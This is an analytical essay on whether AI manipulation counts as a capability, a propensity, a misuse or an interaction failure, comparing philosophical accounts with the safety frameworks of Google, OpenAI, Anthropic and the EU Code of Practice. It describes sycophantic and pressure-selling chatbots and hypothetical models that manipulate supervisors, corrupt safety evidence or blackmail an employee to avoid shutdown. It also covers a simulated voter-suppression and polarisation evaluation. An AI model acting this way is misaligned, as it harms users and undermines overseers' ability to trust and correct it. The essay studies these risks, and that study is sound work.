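# Is AI manipulation a capability, a propensity, a misuse or an interaction failure?

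## What manipulation is, and four ways to classify the risk

AI manipulation is influence by an AI system that changes what a person believes or does by bypassing or weakening that person's reasoning. Examples include a chatbot that invents a deadline to close a sale and a companion app that makes its user feel guilty for logging off. AI developers, lawmakers and researchers largely agree that this can happen, but they classify the risk in four ways, each of which calls for a different response. Some treat it as a capability that a model has or lacks, which calls for tests before release. Others treat it as a propensity that a model picks up in training, which calls for different training. It can also be classified as misuse by people who manipulate others with the model's help, which calls for checks on customers, or as a failure in the interaction between a user and a system, which calls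 for protecting the user during the conversation.

### Persuasion and its relatives

Persuasion, in the broad sense common in AI research, is any influence, fair or unfair, aimed at changing what a person believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Suppose a surgeon wants a hesitant patient to agree to an operation. Laying out the trial results and leaving the patient to weigh them is rational persuasion, because the surgeon offers relevant facts and sound reasons. If he instead lets the patient see that a refusal will upset him, and the patient agrees to avoid upsetting him, he manipulates. The patient has then decided on the basis of the surgeon's mood, which has no bearing on whether the operation is a good idea.

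El-Sayed and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation, as do Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Deception plants a false belief, as when a surgeon says that no other treatment exists, knowing that one does. Manipulation can also use only true statements, as when someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane recounts real, recent crashes.

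Coercion leaves the victim's judgement intact. If the surgeon threatens to send the patient home that night without painkillers, the patient sees that only one bearable option remains and takes it. Carroll and colleagues distinguish coercion, which relies on the victim's ability to decide, from manipulation, which compromises it.

It is hard to say whether nudges are manipulation. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave this name to subtle, deliberate changes in how a choice appears that steer people without force. A surgeon who says "90% survive" instead of "10% die" reports the same figure, but some evidence suggests that more patients then choose the operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) finds no consensus on whether the surgeon has manipulated them. Defenders of nudging point out that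 the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other. The entry responds with an analogy. Passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

These distinctions are easier to define than to apply to a transcript. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence on exercise while shaming the client's body, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the split between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to sustain in practice. Any count of manipulative messages will therefore depend to some degree on how the person counting separates the two.

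### Three accounts, and whether manipulation needs intent

One view is that the guilt trip, the lie and the true story about plane crashes are all forms of hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits misdirection, gaslighting and most tricks that exploit cognitive biases. It also clearly separates manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, which are both done openly.

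But plenty of manipulation, such as nagging, is not hidden. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), describes a marketing professional who specialises in targeted advertising and knows exactly why baby products keep appearing on her screen as she nears thirty, yet still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, a salesman's ploy stops being manipulation once the buyer sees through it, so what the salesman did depends on how alert the buyer was. He worries that this definition favours educating the public over legislating against the perpetrators, because education is easier. A defender could instead define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, which avoids this second argument, but Susser and his co-authors rejected that version, and it doesn't account for the marketing professional's case.

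Robert Noggle argued in a 1996 paper that beliefs, desires and emotions each have a standard to meet, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short of it. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. Nagging and emotional blackmail fit this account less well, because the target may give way without holding a false belief or feeling a misplaced emotion. Noggle's 2025 book therefore widens the account to cover mistakes in general, including acting against one's own better judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not yet clear that pressure always works this way.

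Klenk puts the defining feature in the manipulator's attitude. Manipulation is careless influence, and it has two parts:

- the manipulator aims for someone to do, think or feel something, by some method;
- the manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

On this view, a parent who uses whatever trick works to get a toddler into a coat is manipulating the child, even if the child has good reason to wear it. Klenk accepts that result because he means the definition to be morally neutral and suspects that careless influence is often permissible. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he now calls his view the indifference view, because "careless" suggested that manipulators are lazy, when the typical one is a schemer.

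The three accounts differ on whether software can manipulate. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, so software without intentions can manipulate only as someone's tool. Noggle's 1996 wording also requires someone who makes the attempt. His later version, at least as the encyclopedia entry states it, concerns only how the influence operates, so it seems to allow for a manipulator without a mind. Klenk requires an aim at some effect but no conscious wish to manipulate, which fits software rather well. A system whose training rewards only clicks works towards an effect, and its objective does not include whether its output gives anyone a reason.

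A strict requirement of intent looks too strong even for humans. Small children manipulate before they can form elaborate plans, and the philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman whose extravagant presents make her neglectful relatives feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tests many versions of a website and keeps whichever holds visitors longest. It could easily settle on features that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them. One could deny that this is manipulation, call it manipulation in a looser sense, or trace it back to a designer who took too little care.

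Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four axes that engineers can try to test: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists when influencing a person would raise the reward the system receives in training. More exactly, a causal diagram must contain a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person's beliefs or behaviour. An incentive alone is weak evidence of manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on it. Intent is a further condition, which they attribute to a system that "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that attributing intent in this sense implies nothing about minds or moral status, and does not excuse the designers.

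Henry Ashton, a co-author of the paper, has proposed four conditions for judging whether a system intended a result: it had alternatives, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. Foresight is hard to establish because researchers cannot simply read a language model's picture of the world from its internals. Another test is to change the circumstances and watch how the system responds. If a sales bot switches to flattery when invented deadlines stop working on customers, that looks like planning. If it keeps inventing deadlines, it has probably just copied a phrase from old sales letters. Carroll and colleagues find no consensus yet on how to measure intent, but if intent were left out, a system that tries something manipulative once, at random, during training would count as a manipulator.

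El-Sayed and colleagues leave intent out of their definition. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and likely to degrade the person's decision-making. This is surely more workable for measurement. A customer who loses money because of an invented deadline is harmed whether or not anyone planned it. Intent still matters when deciding who is to blame.

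### Process harm and outcome harm

Manipulation can wrong a person in two ways. Process harm is the wrong done by the attempt itself, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm is the damage that follows when the attempt changes what the person believes or does.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. El-Sayed and colleagues describe an AI system that uses honest argument to persuade someone to eat more healthily, after which the person develops an eating disorder. This is outcome harm without process harm. In the opposite case, a friend uses a guilt trip to stop a woman going back to an abusive partner. The outcome is good, but many people would still say that a straight conversation would have been better. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, add that outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes the person's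 mind or conduct and the change is against the person's interests.

Process harm appeals to developers because they can look for it in the model's replies before release, without waiting to see what happens to users. Outcomes also vary by person. Advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. But the claim that manipulation always does process harm is less certain than the AI papers suggest. El-Sayed and colleagues write of "widespread consensus", yet the philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, because so much of it consists of smoothing over awkward moments and calming other people's insecurities. His concept of manipulation is very wide. The presumption of harm is much easier to defend for the narrower kind that weakens someone's reasoning about money, health or a vote.

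### The four placements

| Placement | Definition | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model can do when someone tries to get it to do it | What can the system do? |
| Propensity | How often a model does something under stated conditions | What does it tend to do? |
| Misuse | Harm that a person or organisation brings about by using a model for a harmful end | Who wants the harm? |
| Interaction failure | Harm that arises from the exchange between a user and a system, and that nobody could read off either alone | Where does the harm arise? |

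The four classifications answer different questions, so more than one can apply to the same case. For example, a model can have both the capability to manipulate people and a propensity to do so.

Capability and propensity are both facts about a model, and people often confuse them. A model might be able to manipulate very well but rarely do it, or it might try constantly and do it badly, in which case each attempt still causes process harm. A claim about propensity is meaningful only if it states the conditions, and an instruction to manipulate is one such condition. Akbulut and colleagues therefore ran the same model twice, once with instructions to use manipulative tactics and once with only a hidden goal.

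Misuse requires a person or organisation with a harmful aim. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, an essay on a Cardiff University blog, distinguishes the fraudsters and propagandists whose work generative AI makes easier from people who mean no harm but may manipulate unwittingly. For example, a charity worker who asks a chatbot for a stronger appeal and sends out a guilt trip without recognising it as one has not misused the chatbot.

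The argument for the last row is that manipulation requires two parties. Akbulut and colleagues call it "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", meaning that an attempt succeeds only if a person changes their view. That shows that success depends on both parties, but not that the harm can't be attributed to one of them alone. Even a lie that would deceive almost anyone needs a listener, and the liar is still responsible for it.

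### One sale, four explanations

Suppose a woman asks an investment chatbot where to put her savings. Half an hour later she has moved nearly all of them into a fund far too risky for her. That sale could have come about in four ways.

In one case, a fraudster runs the website. He earns a commission on the fund and has instructed the chatbot to recommend it, play down the losses and say that the offer closes tonight. This is misuse, and it counts as manipulation under all three philosophical accounts. The other classifications also apply. The scheme works only if the model can carry out such instructions convincingly (capability) and does not refuse them (propensity).

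In another case, nobody ordered this. The company trained the chatbot on a reward for completed sales, and over many conversations the model drifted towards whatever closed them, including talk of deadlines. Carroll and colleagues describe the same mechanism in recommender systems, which can learn to keep people watching a long video series because they have already put hours into it. The chatbot earns its reward by influencing what customers believe. Propensity is the natural label, but it is incomplete if the managers notice the deadlines, see what they earn and leave them in, because the organisation is then knowingly using a model to harmful effect.

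In the third history, the chatbot is good enough to sway anyone. It makes the case for the fund so well that a cautious customer would have bought it too. This is capability, and it differs from the others because an ability does nothing until an order, a trained habit, or just a customer's question about the fund's merits brings it into use. It may not even be manipulation. If the chatbot won her over with accurate figures and fair arguments, it persuaded her rationally, even though the outcome was bad. A test that records only how many minds a model changes cannot distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion.

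In the last version, the customer arrives frightened of inflation. She asks whether cash is losing value, and the chatbot agrees that it is. She asks whether waiting would be foolish, and it agrees again because it tends to go along with users at the expense of their interests, which researchers call sycophancy. Each agreement makes her more certain, and the chatbot agrees more warmly as her certainty grows. No single reply would alarm a reviewer. This is an interaction failure because the outcome depends on both the customer and the chatbot. A calm customer would have left her savings where they were after talking to the same chatbot, and a blunter chatbot would have slowed this customer down.

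This case could be seen as just another example of propensity, since sycophancy is a tendency of the model, and a tester could and should measure it with frightened users over forty messages. But the test conditions would then include the customer, so the resulting figure would no longer describe the model alone. It is also unclear whether anyone manipulated her. If manipulation requires intent, no one did. On Klenk's view, the answer depends on whether a tendency to agree counts as an aim.

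### Sorting by cause

A common alternative is to sort AI risks by what brings them about. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's version, which has four areas:

- misuse, in which a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent;
- misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend;
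- mistakes, in which the system does not know that a short run of its outputs will cause harm;
- structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or systems and which no change to a single one of them would have prevented.

They group risks this way because different causes need different remedies. A bad human actor, for example, has to be handled differently from a bad AI. They say the areas can overlap and do not cover every risk. Their paper is about harm to humanity as a whole, but they say the areas apply to AI harms in general, so it is fair to test them on the chatbot.

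The fraudster is a clear case of misuse. The sales-trained chatbot is probably misalignment, since Shah and colleagues extend "knowingly" to cover a learned bias that works like an instinct. But that is true only if the developer disapproves of the pressure selling. If the developer is content with it, nothing has happened against the developer's intent, and neither misuse nor misalignment applies as Shah and colleagues define them. The frightened customer is harder to place. Her case is not misuse, because she is not an adversary, and it is hard to call it misalignment, because it is a stretch to say that the chatbot knew it was hurting her. It does not fit their definition of a mistake, because the harm built up over a long exchange rather than a short run of outputs. It is not structural either, because a less agreeable chatbot would have prevented it.

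Shah and colleagues treat capability as a step in dealing with misuse, not as one of the four areas. They first test whether a model is able to cause severe harm, and add safeguards only if it is. That order makes sense when the worry is an adversary looking for a powerful tool. It offers less protection against the sales-trained chatbot and the agreeable one, which could both cost a customer her savings with ordinary persuasive ability.

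## Where AI companies put manipulation in their safety frameworks

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list the severe risks they watch for and the point at which each risk calls for extra safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all address manipulation in theirs but classify it differently. Google sets a capability threshold for manipulation and treats the danger as misuse. OpenAI names manipulation as a risk, sets no threshold, and relies mainly on monitoring for abuse after release. In one document, Anthropic measures whether a model could run an influence campaign. In another, it recommends that developers gather evidence that their models have no tendency to manipulate users.

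All of these frameworks concern harm on a very large scale. A chatbot that talked one woman into a bad investment would fall far below their thresholds, though one that did the same to millions of savers might reach them. The companies handle smaller harms through usage policies, product rules and ordinary safety training. A company whose framework leaves out manipulation may therefore still address it, but the framework gives the company no specific reason to test for manipulation or to hold back a model because of it.

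### Google: a capability threshold under misuse

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. To set each level, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and determines the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so.

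The first version of Google's framework, published in May 2024, had no level for manipulation. Google added one in version 3.0, in September 2025, and kept it in version 3.1, released on 17 April 2026. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared company frameworks in November 2025 and listed manipulation with weapons and cyberattacks among Google's misuse risks.

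A model reaches Google's level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" as people interact with it in high-stakes settings that Google has identified, and if this would reasonably lead to severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and warns that the level may change considerably. The framework does not list these settings or give a figure for "substantially", so an outside tester could not tell from the definition alone whether a model had reached the level.

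Google lists manipulation under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm, but the wording of the manipulation level does not quite match that definition. For weapons and cyberattacks, Google writes of "uplift", the extra help that an attacker gets from the model. The manipulation level describes what the model can do to the people who talk to it, without mentioning an attacker. A model could have that effect because a fraudster instructed it to or because it was trained with a badly chosen reward.

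The safeguards, however, are mostly designed for the fraudster. They may include:

- safety training, for example to make the model refuse harmful requests;
- monitoring of how people use the model;
- action against abusive accounts, and checks on who users are;
- finding and fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals;
- rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses.

Much of this would not stop a chatbot that learned to invent deadlines because its training rewarded completed sales. The company running it may be a verified customer in good standing, and nobody has jailbroken the model. Safety training could help, but only if it covered the model's own sales tactics as well as harmful requests.

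Before Google first releases a new frontier model to outsiders, it assesses the model against its thresholds, mainly through what it calls early warning evaluations. The framework does not prescribe a specific test for manipulation. If a model has reached the critical level, Google develops safeguards, tests how robust they are, and writes a safety case, which argues that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before the release, and Google may revise its assessment after incidents.

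Google also recommends a security level for protecting the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model without its safeguards. For manipulation it recommends Security Level 2+, which is level 2 on a scale by the research organisation RAND plus defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It recommends the same level for weapons and cyberattacks, level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams.

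For manipulation, Google sees little reason to ask for further security measures that would seriously hold back innovation, because it expects the harm to build up relatively slowly and thinks society has workable defences against large-scale misuse. This reasoning is plausible for a disinformation campaign, which journalists, platforms and political opponents can expose while it is still running. It is weaker for private conversations, because slow harm leaves time to respond only if someone notices it, and a person whose beliefs shift over months of talking to a chatbot may be the last to notice. Google does not explain which social defences it has in mind.

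### What counts in Google's decision to release a model

The choice of heading also affects what evidence Google considers. For a model that has reached a misuse threshold, Google lists these considerations in judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable:

- how effective the safeguards are;
- how widely it will deploy the model;
- what other public models can do, and how well their developers have protected them;
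- how often related harm has happened, and how severe it was.

Google's considerations for risks from automated AI research and from misalignment include "information pertaining to model propensities", but its list for misuse does not mention propensities. At the lowest misalignment threshold, Google may accept a model solely because it is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

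This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Google offers the misuse list as examples, so it could also consider propensities, and it already uses them to decide which risks deserve attention. It also mentions refusal rates, which measure a model's propensity to turn down harmful requests, as evidence that safeguards work. The misuse list leaves out how often a model manipulates people when nobody has asked it to.

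That omission makes sense if the danger is a human adversary, who already intends harm. It matters more for models below the threshold. Google deems a model that has reached none of its thresholds acceptable because, by its reasoning, the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. A model that is only moderately good at manipulation but attempts it in every conversation would therefore pass. For weapons and misalignment, Google also has a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, meant to catch significant harm that falls short of severe. It has no such level for manipulation, though it says it may add more levels.

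The comparison with other public models is also better suited to misuse. Google reasons that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. This may well be true for a fraudster, who can use a rival's model instead. But a customer talking to Google's model is no safer because an equally manipulative chatbot exists elsewhere.

### OpenAI: dropped in 2025, back in 2026

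OpenAI set thresholds for persuasion well before Google did. Its first *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. The company rated models in each category from low to critical and could release only those that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place. This first version treated persuasion as a capability, judged by how good a model was at changing minds.

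In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework and took persuasion out. To be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new in kind, and its harm had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Some critics saw the removal as a retreat. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave; its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying; and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations. Persuasion was not among the OpenAI risk categories that the Future of Life Institute listed in November 2025. The institute listed biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as tracked categories, and long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks as areas for further research.

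The new criteria are more easily met by risks that arrive as a single event. Persuasion might fail them because people usually change their minds gradually and can change them back, and Google's remark about slow harm also suggests this. Yet a model that slowly made a large part of the electorate more credulous would do serious damage without causing an incident that anyone could date.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It wrote this separate document to meet its legal duties, chiefly under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess. OpenAI still uses the *Preparedness Framework* as its own approach to the most serious risks.

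In the new document, OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior". That phrase could cover a model that manipulates on its own initiative, but OpenAI's examples all involve people using a model for harmful ends. They are influence operations, election interference, and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. So OpenAI mostly describes misuse, although, unlike Google, it does not put the risk under that heading.

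The document covers three other risks: cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI sets three tiers for each of these and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, but it does neither for manipulation. In the bottom tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model gives help equivalent to public resources or assists with known methods of attack. In the top tier, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.

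OpenAI gives two reasons for the difference. Manipulation is a new category of systemic risk, and the company is still early in working out how to assess it. It also believes that many of the risks are best addressed through measures around the model, such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing the model beforehand.

There is a good case for relying on monitoring after release to catch influence operations. A request for fifty short posts about a local election looks much the same whether it comes from a campaign volunteer or a troll farm. The operation becomes visible in the pattern across accounts and weeks, which a test before release cannot reveal. Monitoring can also show which tactics people actually use, which testers have to guess.

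Other forms of manipulation fit the argument less well. Monitoring starts only once people are exposed, and what it catches depends on what the monitors are looking for. A detector for coordinated political campaigns isn't designed to flag a long, private conversation in which a chatbot keeps agreeing with a frightened investor. Monitors also can't learn from a troll farm's use of a model how the same model treats users with no harmful purpose.

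A test before release can also stop the release. OpenAI has a general rule against deploying a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and this formally applies to manipulation. But OpenAI reviews a category's tiers when deciding whether to accept a risk. Without tiers or an estimate of the harm from manipulation, it is hard to see what test result would lead the company to withhold a model.

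OpenAI puts some related behaviour under loss of control. This category covers models that evade their developer's controls, and OpenAI considers a model's ability to deceive when it sets the tiers. The category also covers autonomous conduct that would count as extortion if a human did it, so it would include a model that blackmailed an employee to avoid being shut down. It might also include a model that made the employee feel guilty about shutting it down, but because the model was resisting control, not because of the manipulation itself.

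### Anthropic: propensity in the voluntary policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, by which the company means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, rewrote the policy in February 2026, and has revised it four times since. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for persuasion. The changelog does not mention a persuasion threshold in any earlier version.

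In Anthropic's framework, manipulation is something a misaligned model might do. The threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. Anthropic recommends that developers of such systems make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The argument may include "evidence that AI models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". This is the clearest example in these frameworks of treating manipulation as a propensity.

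Anthropic does not promise to produce this evidence. A table in its framework separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and lists the evidence on manipulation under the recommendations. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, because a careful developer that paused alone might leave AI development to careless ones. For this threshold, it plans to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk in reports it publishes every three to six months. It expects to keep meeting the industry standard but does not guarantee it.

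Evidence on propensity is also only one of several options. A developer could restrict what the model can reach inside the company and review the code it writes, show that it lacks the ability to sabotage anything irreversibly, or monitor its behaviour. Anthropic expects the argument to combine some of these. At the higher threshold for automated research, it recommends similar measures to a greater degree. It adds that by then models may be doing much of the work of assessing risk, and may be good enough at deception and manipulation to corrupt the evidence that they are safe, so analysts would have to consider whether the models had done so.

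Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models working inside AI companies, and later perhaps to models in government and other high-stakes settings, so the people at risk are not mainly consumers. The typical victim would be an engineer whom a model persuades to skip a security check, and the harm would come from what the model could do afterwards. The policy also describes models manipulating things other than people, such as tests or the training of their successors.

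### Anthropic: capability in the compliance framework

Anthropic deals with influence campaigns in a different document. In December 2025 it announced its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which sets out how it meets the Californian law and other regulatory requirements. The announcement listed cyberattacks, weapons, AI sabotage and loss of control, but did not mention manipulation. By July 2026 Anthropic described the framework as covering harmful manipulation. Either the company added the risk in between or the announcement left it out.

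Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on its tests dated 1 September, describes two tiers:

- At Tier 1, a model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors.
- At Tier 2, it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish, choosing its targets systematically, with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships and exploit trust on its own, and to manipulate people's beliefs over the long term without their knowledge.

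Tier 1 is mostly about logistics. A model could reach it by opening accounts, scheduling posts and tracking results, without being any better than a human at changing minds. Only Tier 2 requires manipulation itself. It specifies that targets be unaware, which is close to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of manipulation as hidden influence, so open guilt-tripping would not meet that condition.

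Anthropic tests for these abilities by giving the model simulated social media platforms, with tools for creating accounts, posting and measuring the response. The model has to keep a campaign going for several simulated weeks while the platforms ban accounts and limit how fast it can post. In one scenario it tries to discourage supporters of a candidate from voting. In the other it looks for divisions between demographic groups and inflames them with emotional messages. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reports the median score at the hardest level.

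The company uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, with reduced training against harmful behaviour, to find out what the model could do if it didn't refuse. This version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 on voter suppression and 28.5 on polarisation, compared with 23.5 and 26 for Claude Opus 5.

Mythos 5.1's scores fall within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive for two reasons. First, the model scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate levels of ability near the threshold. Second, the targets were simulated users played by Claude, so the test could not show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief afterwards. The fully trained versions refused to take part in either scenario.

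Anthropic's second reason is sound, because Tier 2 depends partly on effects on real people, which no score against simulated people can establish. But an inconclusive result does not settle what to do in the meantime. OpenAI writes that, out of caution, it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. Anthropic did not do that here, but said it was strengthening its safeguards while it developed a more realistic test. The models' refusals make this choice easier to defend, as long as nobody finds a way around them.

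### Why one company can have two placements

Anthropic's two documents are consistent because they cover different manipulators. The compliance framework covers a person with a political aim who uses the model against the public, while the voluntary policy covers a model that pursues a bad end and manipulates the people who are supposed to supervise it. The tests therefore differ. To measure how much a propagandist could gain, Anthropic weakens the model's refusals and tests what it can do. A tester who wants to know whether a model manipulates its users unprompted has to study it with its normal training intact, since that training partly shapes the tendency.

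The documents also have different purposes. Anthropic wants to keep its voluntary policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and says it will use separate documents for legal requirements that go further or simply differ. OpenAI similarly says that its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently from its legal framework, and that its own practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires. For manipulation, though, OpenAI's legal document goes further, because it covers a risk that the company had removed from its own framework a year earlier.

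A single document is therefore a poor guide to a company's position. Someone who read only Anthropic's voluntary policy would conclude that the company has no threshold for influence campaigns, while a reader of just its compliance framework could miss the concern about models manipulating their supervisors. A company may also include a threshold in a compliance document mainly because a regulator requires it, so the threshold does not show that the company considers the risk one of the gravest.

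Interaction failure has no clear place in any of the frameworks. Google comes closest by defining its threshold over the course of interactions, but it treats the danger as misuse. The companies do examine some harmful conversations elsewhere. In its tests on disordered eating, for example, Anthropic checked whether the model promised users unconditional availability or presented itself as a confidant. It found that Mythos 5.1 did so less than before and counted this as an improvement, partly because users might then look for other support. That check is close to the problem of the frightened investor, but it belongs to Anthropic's general safety testing and doesn't affect either manipulation tier.

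### The frameworks compared

| Document | Date | Placement | Threshold | Test | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, first version | December 2023 | Capability | Four levels of persuasion, from low to critical | Rating of each model's persuasive ability | Release only at medium or lower after safeguards |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, second version | April 2025 | Outside the framework | None | None | Rules on model behaviour and political use, misuse investigations |
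| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 | April 2026 | Capability threshold under misuse | One exploratory level: systematic, substantial change in beliefs and behaviour, with severe harm | Capability assessment before first external release; no specific manipulation test | Misuse safeguards and a safety case; Security Level 2+ recommended for weights |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | Mainly misuse | None | None specified; approach still in development | Mainly monitoring after release |
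| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | July 2026 | Propensity, as part of misalignment | None for persuasion; one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Evidence of no propensity to manipulate users, recommended to the industry as one option | Internal restrictions and monitoring, also recommended |
| Anthropic, *Frontier Compliance Framework* | December 2025; tiers as described in September 2026 | Capability for misuse | Two tiers of ability to run influence campaigns | Simulated campaign with a helpful-only model | Training to refuse; further measures in development |

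## Where laws and public bodies put manipulation

The European Union addresses AI manipulation mainly through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and Article 5 of the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The Code sets out how developers of the most advanced models can assess and reduce severe risks, including manipulation. To some extent, it treats manipulation as a capability, a propensity, a misuse and an interaction failure. Article 5 bans some manipulative AI systems outright. It applies to the products people use, such as an investment chatbot, rather than to the models they are built on. The ban depends mainly on the technique a system uses and the harm that follows.

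### The Code of Practice: four placements in one document

The European Commission published the Code in July 2025. It is voluntary. Following it helps a company show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, but is not conclusive proof. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, cover manipulation in the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with "systemic risk". In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs explain that they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. Manipulation, or something that bears on it, comes up in four parts of the appendix on risks:

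| Part | What it lists | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3.1 | Capabilities to manipulate, persuade or deceive | Capability |
| 1.3.2 | A tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to manipulate | Propensity |
| 1.3.3 | The number of users, the vulnerability of the environment, and the number and motivation of malicious actors | Misuse and conditions of use |
| 1.4 | "Harmful manipulation", one of four risks that every signatory must assess | Mostly misuse, with elements of the others |

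The first three parts list sources of risk, and the last lists the risks themselves. The Code therefore treats capability and propensity as two possible causes of manipulation, not as rival descriptions of it. The size of the audience and how easily it can be influenced are also possible causes. This is sensible, because a company that finds one cause still has to look for the others.

The definition of the risk is less even-handed. Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as the risk of "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting either the public on a large scale or people who make high-stakes decisions. "Enabling" and "targeting" suggest a person with a plan who uses the model as a tool. But the definition also mentions multi-turn interactions and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, and both could describe a chatbot that nobody has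 instructed to manipulate. Under this definition, a finance minister would count as a target on her own, while a private saver would count only as part of a large population.

The definition lists persuasion as one of the means, alongside deception and personalised targeting. A model that changed millions of minds with accurate facts and fair arguments could therefore raise the risk, even though it would not be manipulating anyone in the sense of bypassing their reasoning. This may be a reasonable precaution for a company that wants to know how far its model could shift an election. But evidence of strong persuasion under the Code is not enough to show manipulation.

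The AI Act, the law behind the Code, also singles out capability by defining systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition suits an autonomous influence campaign that only the best models could run, but it is a poor fit for flattery and invented deadlines, since much weaker models can produce both.

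### What a signatory must do about manipulation

A company that signs the Code has to take harmful manipulation through a full risk assessment before it releases a model:

1. It identifies the risk. For harmful manipulation this step is automatic, so a company cannot decide that the subject is irrelevant to its model.
2. It writes scenarios in which the harm could come about.
3. It tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
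4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error.
5. If the risk is too high, it restricts or withholds the model, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
6. It reports the results and its reasons for going ahead to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models.

To decide what risk is acceptable, the company must set measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached. Companies may use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four the Code specifies. OpenAI's published compliance document has no tiers for manipulation, although the Code lets companies remove sensitive material from the public version.

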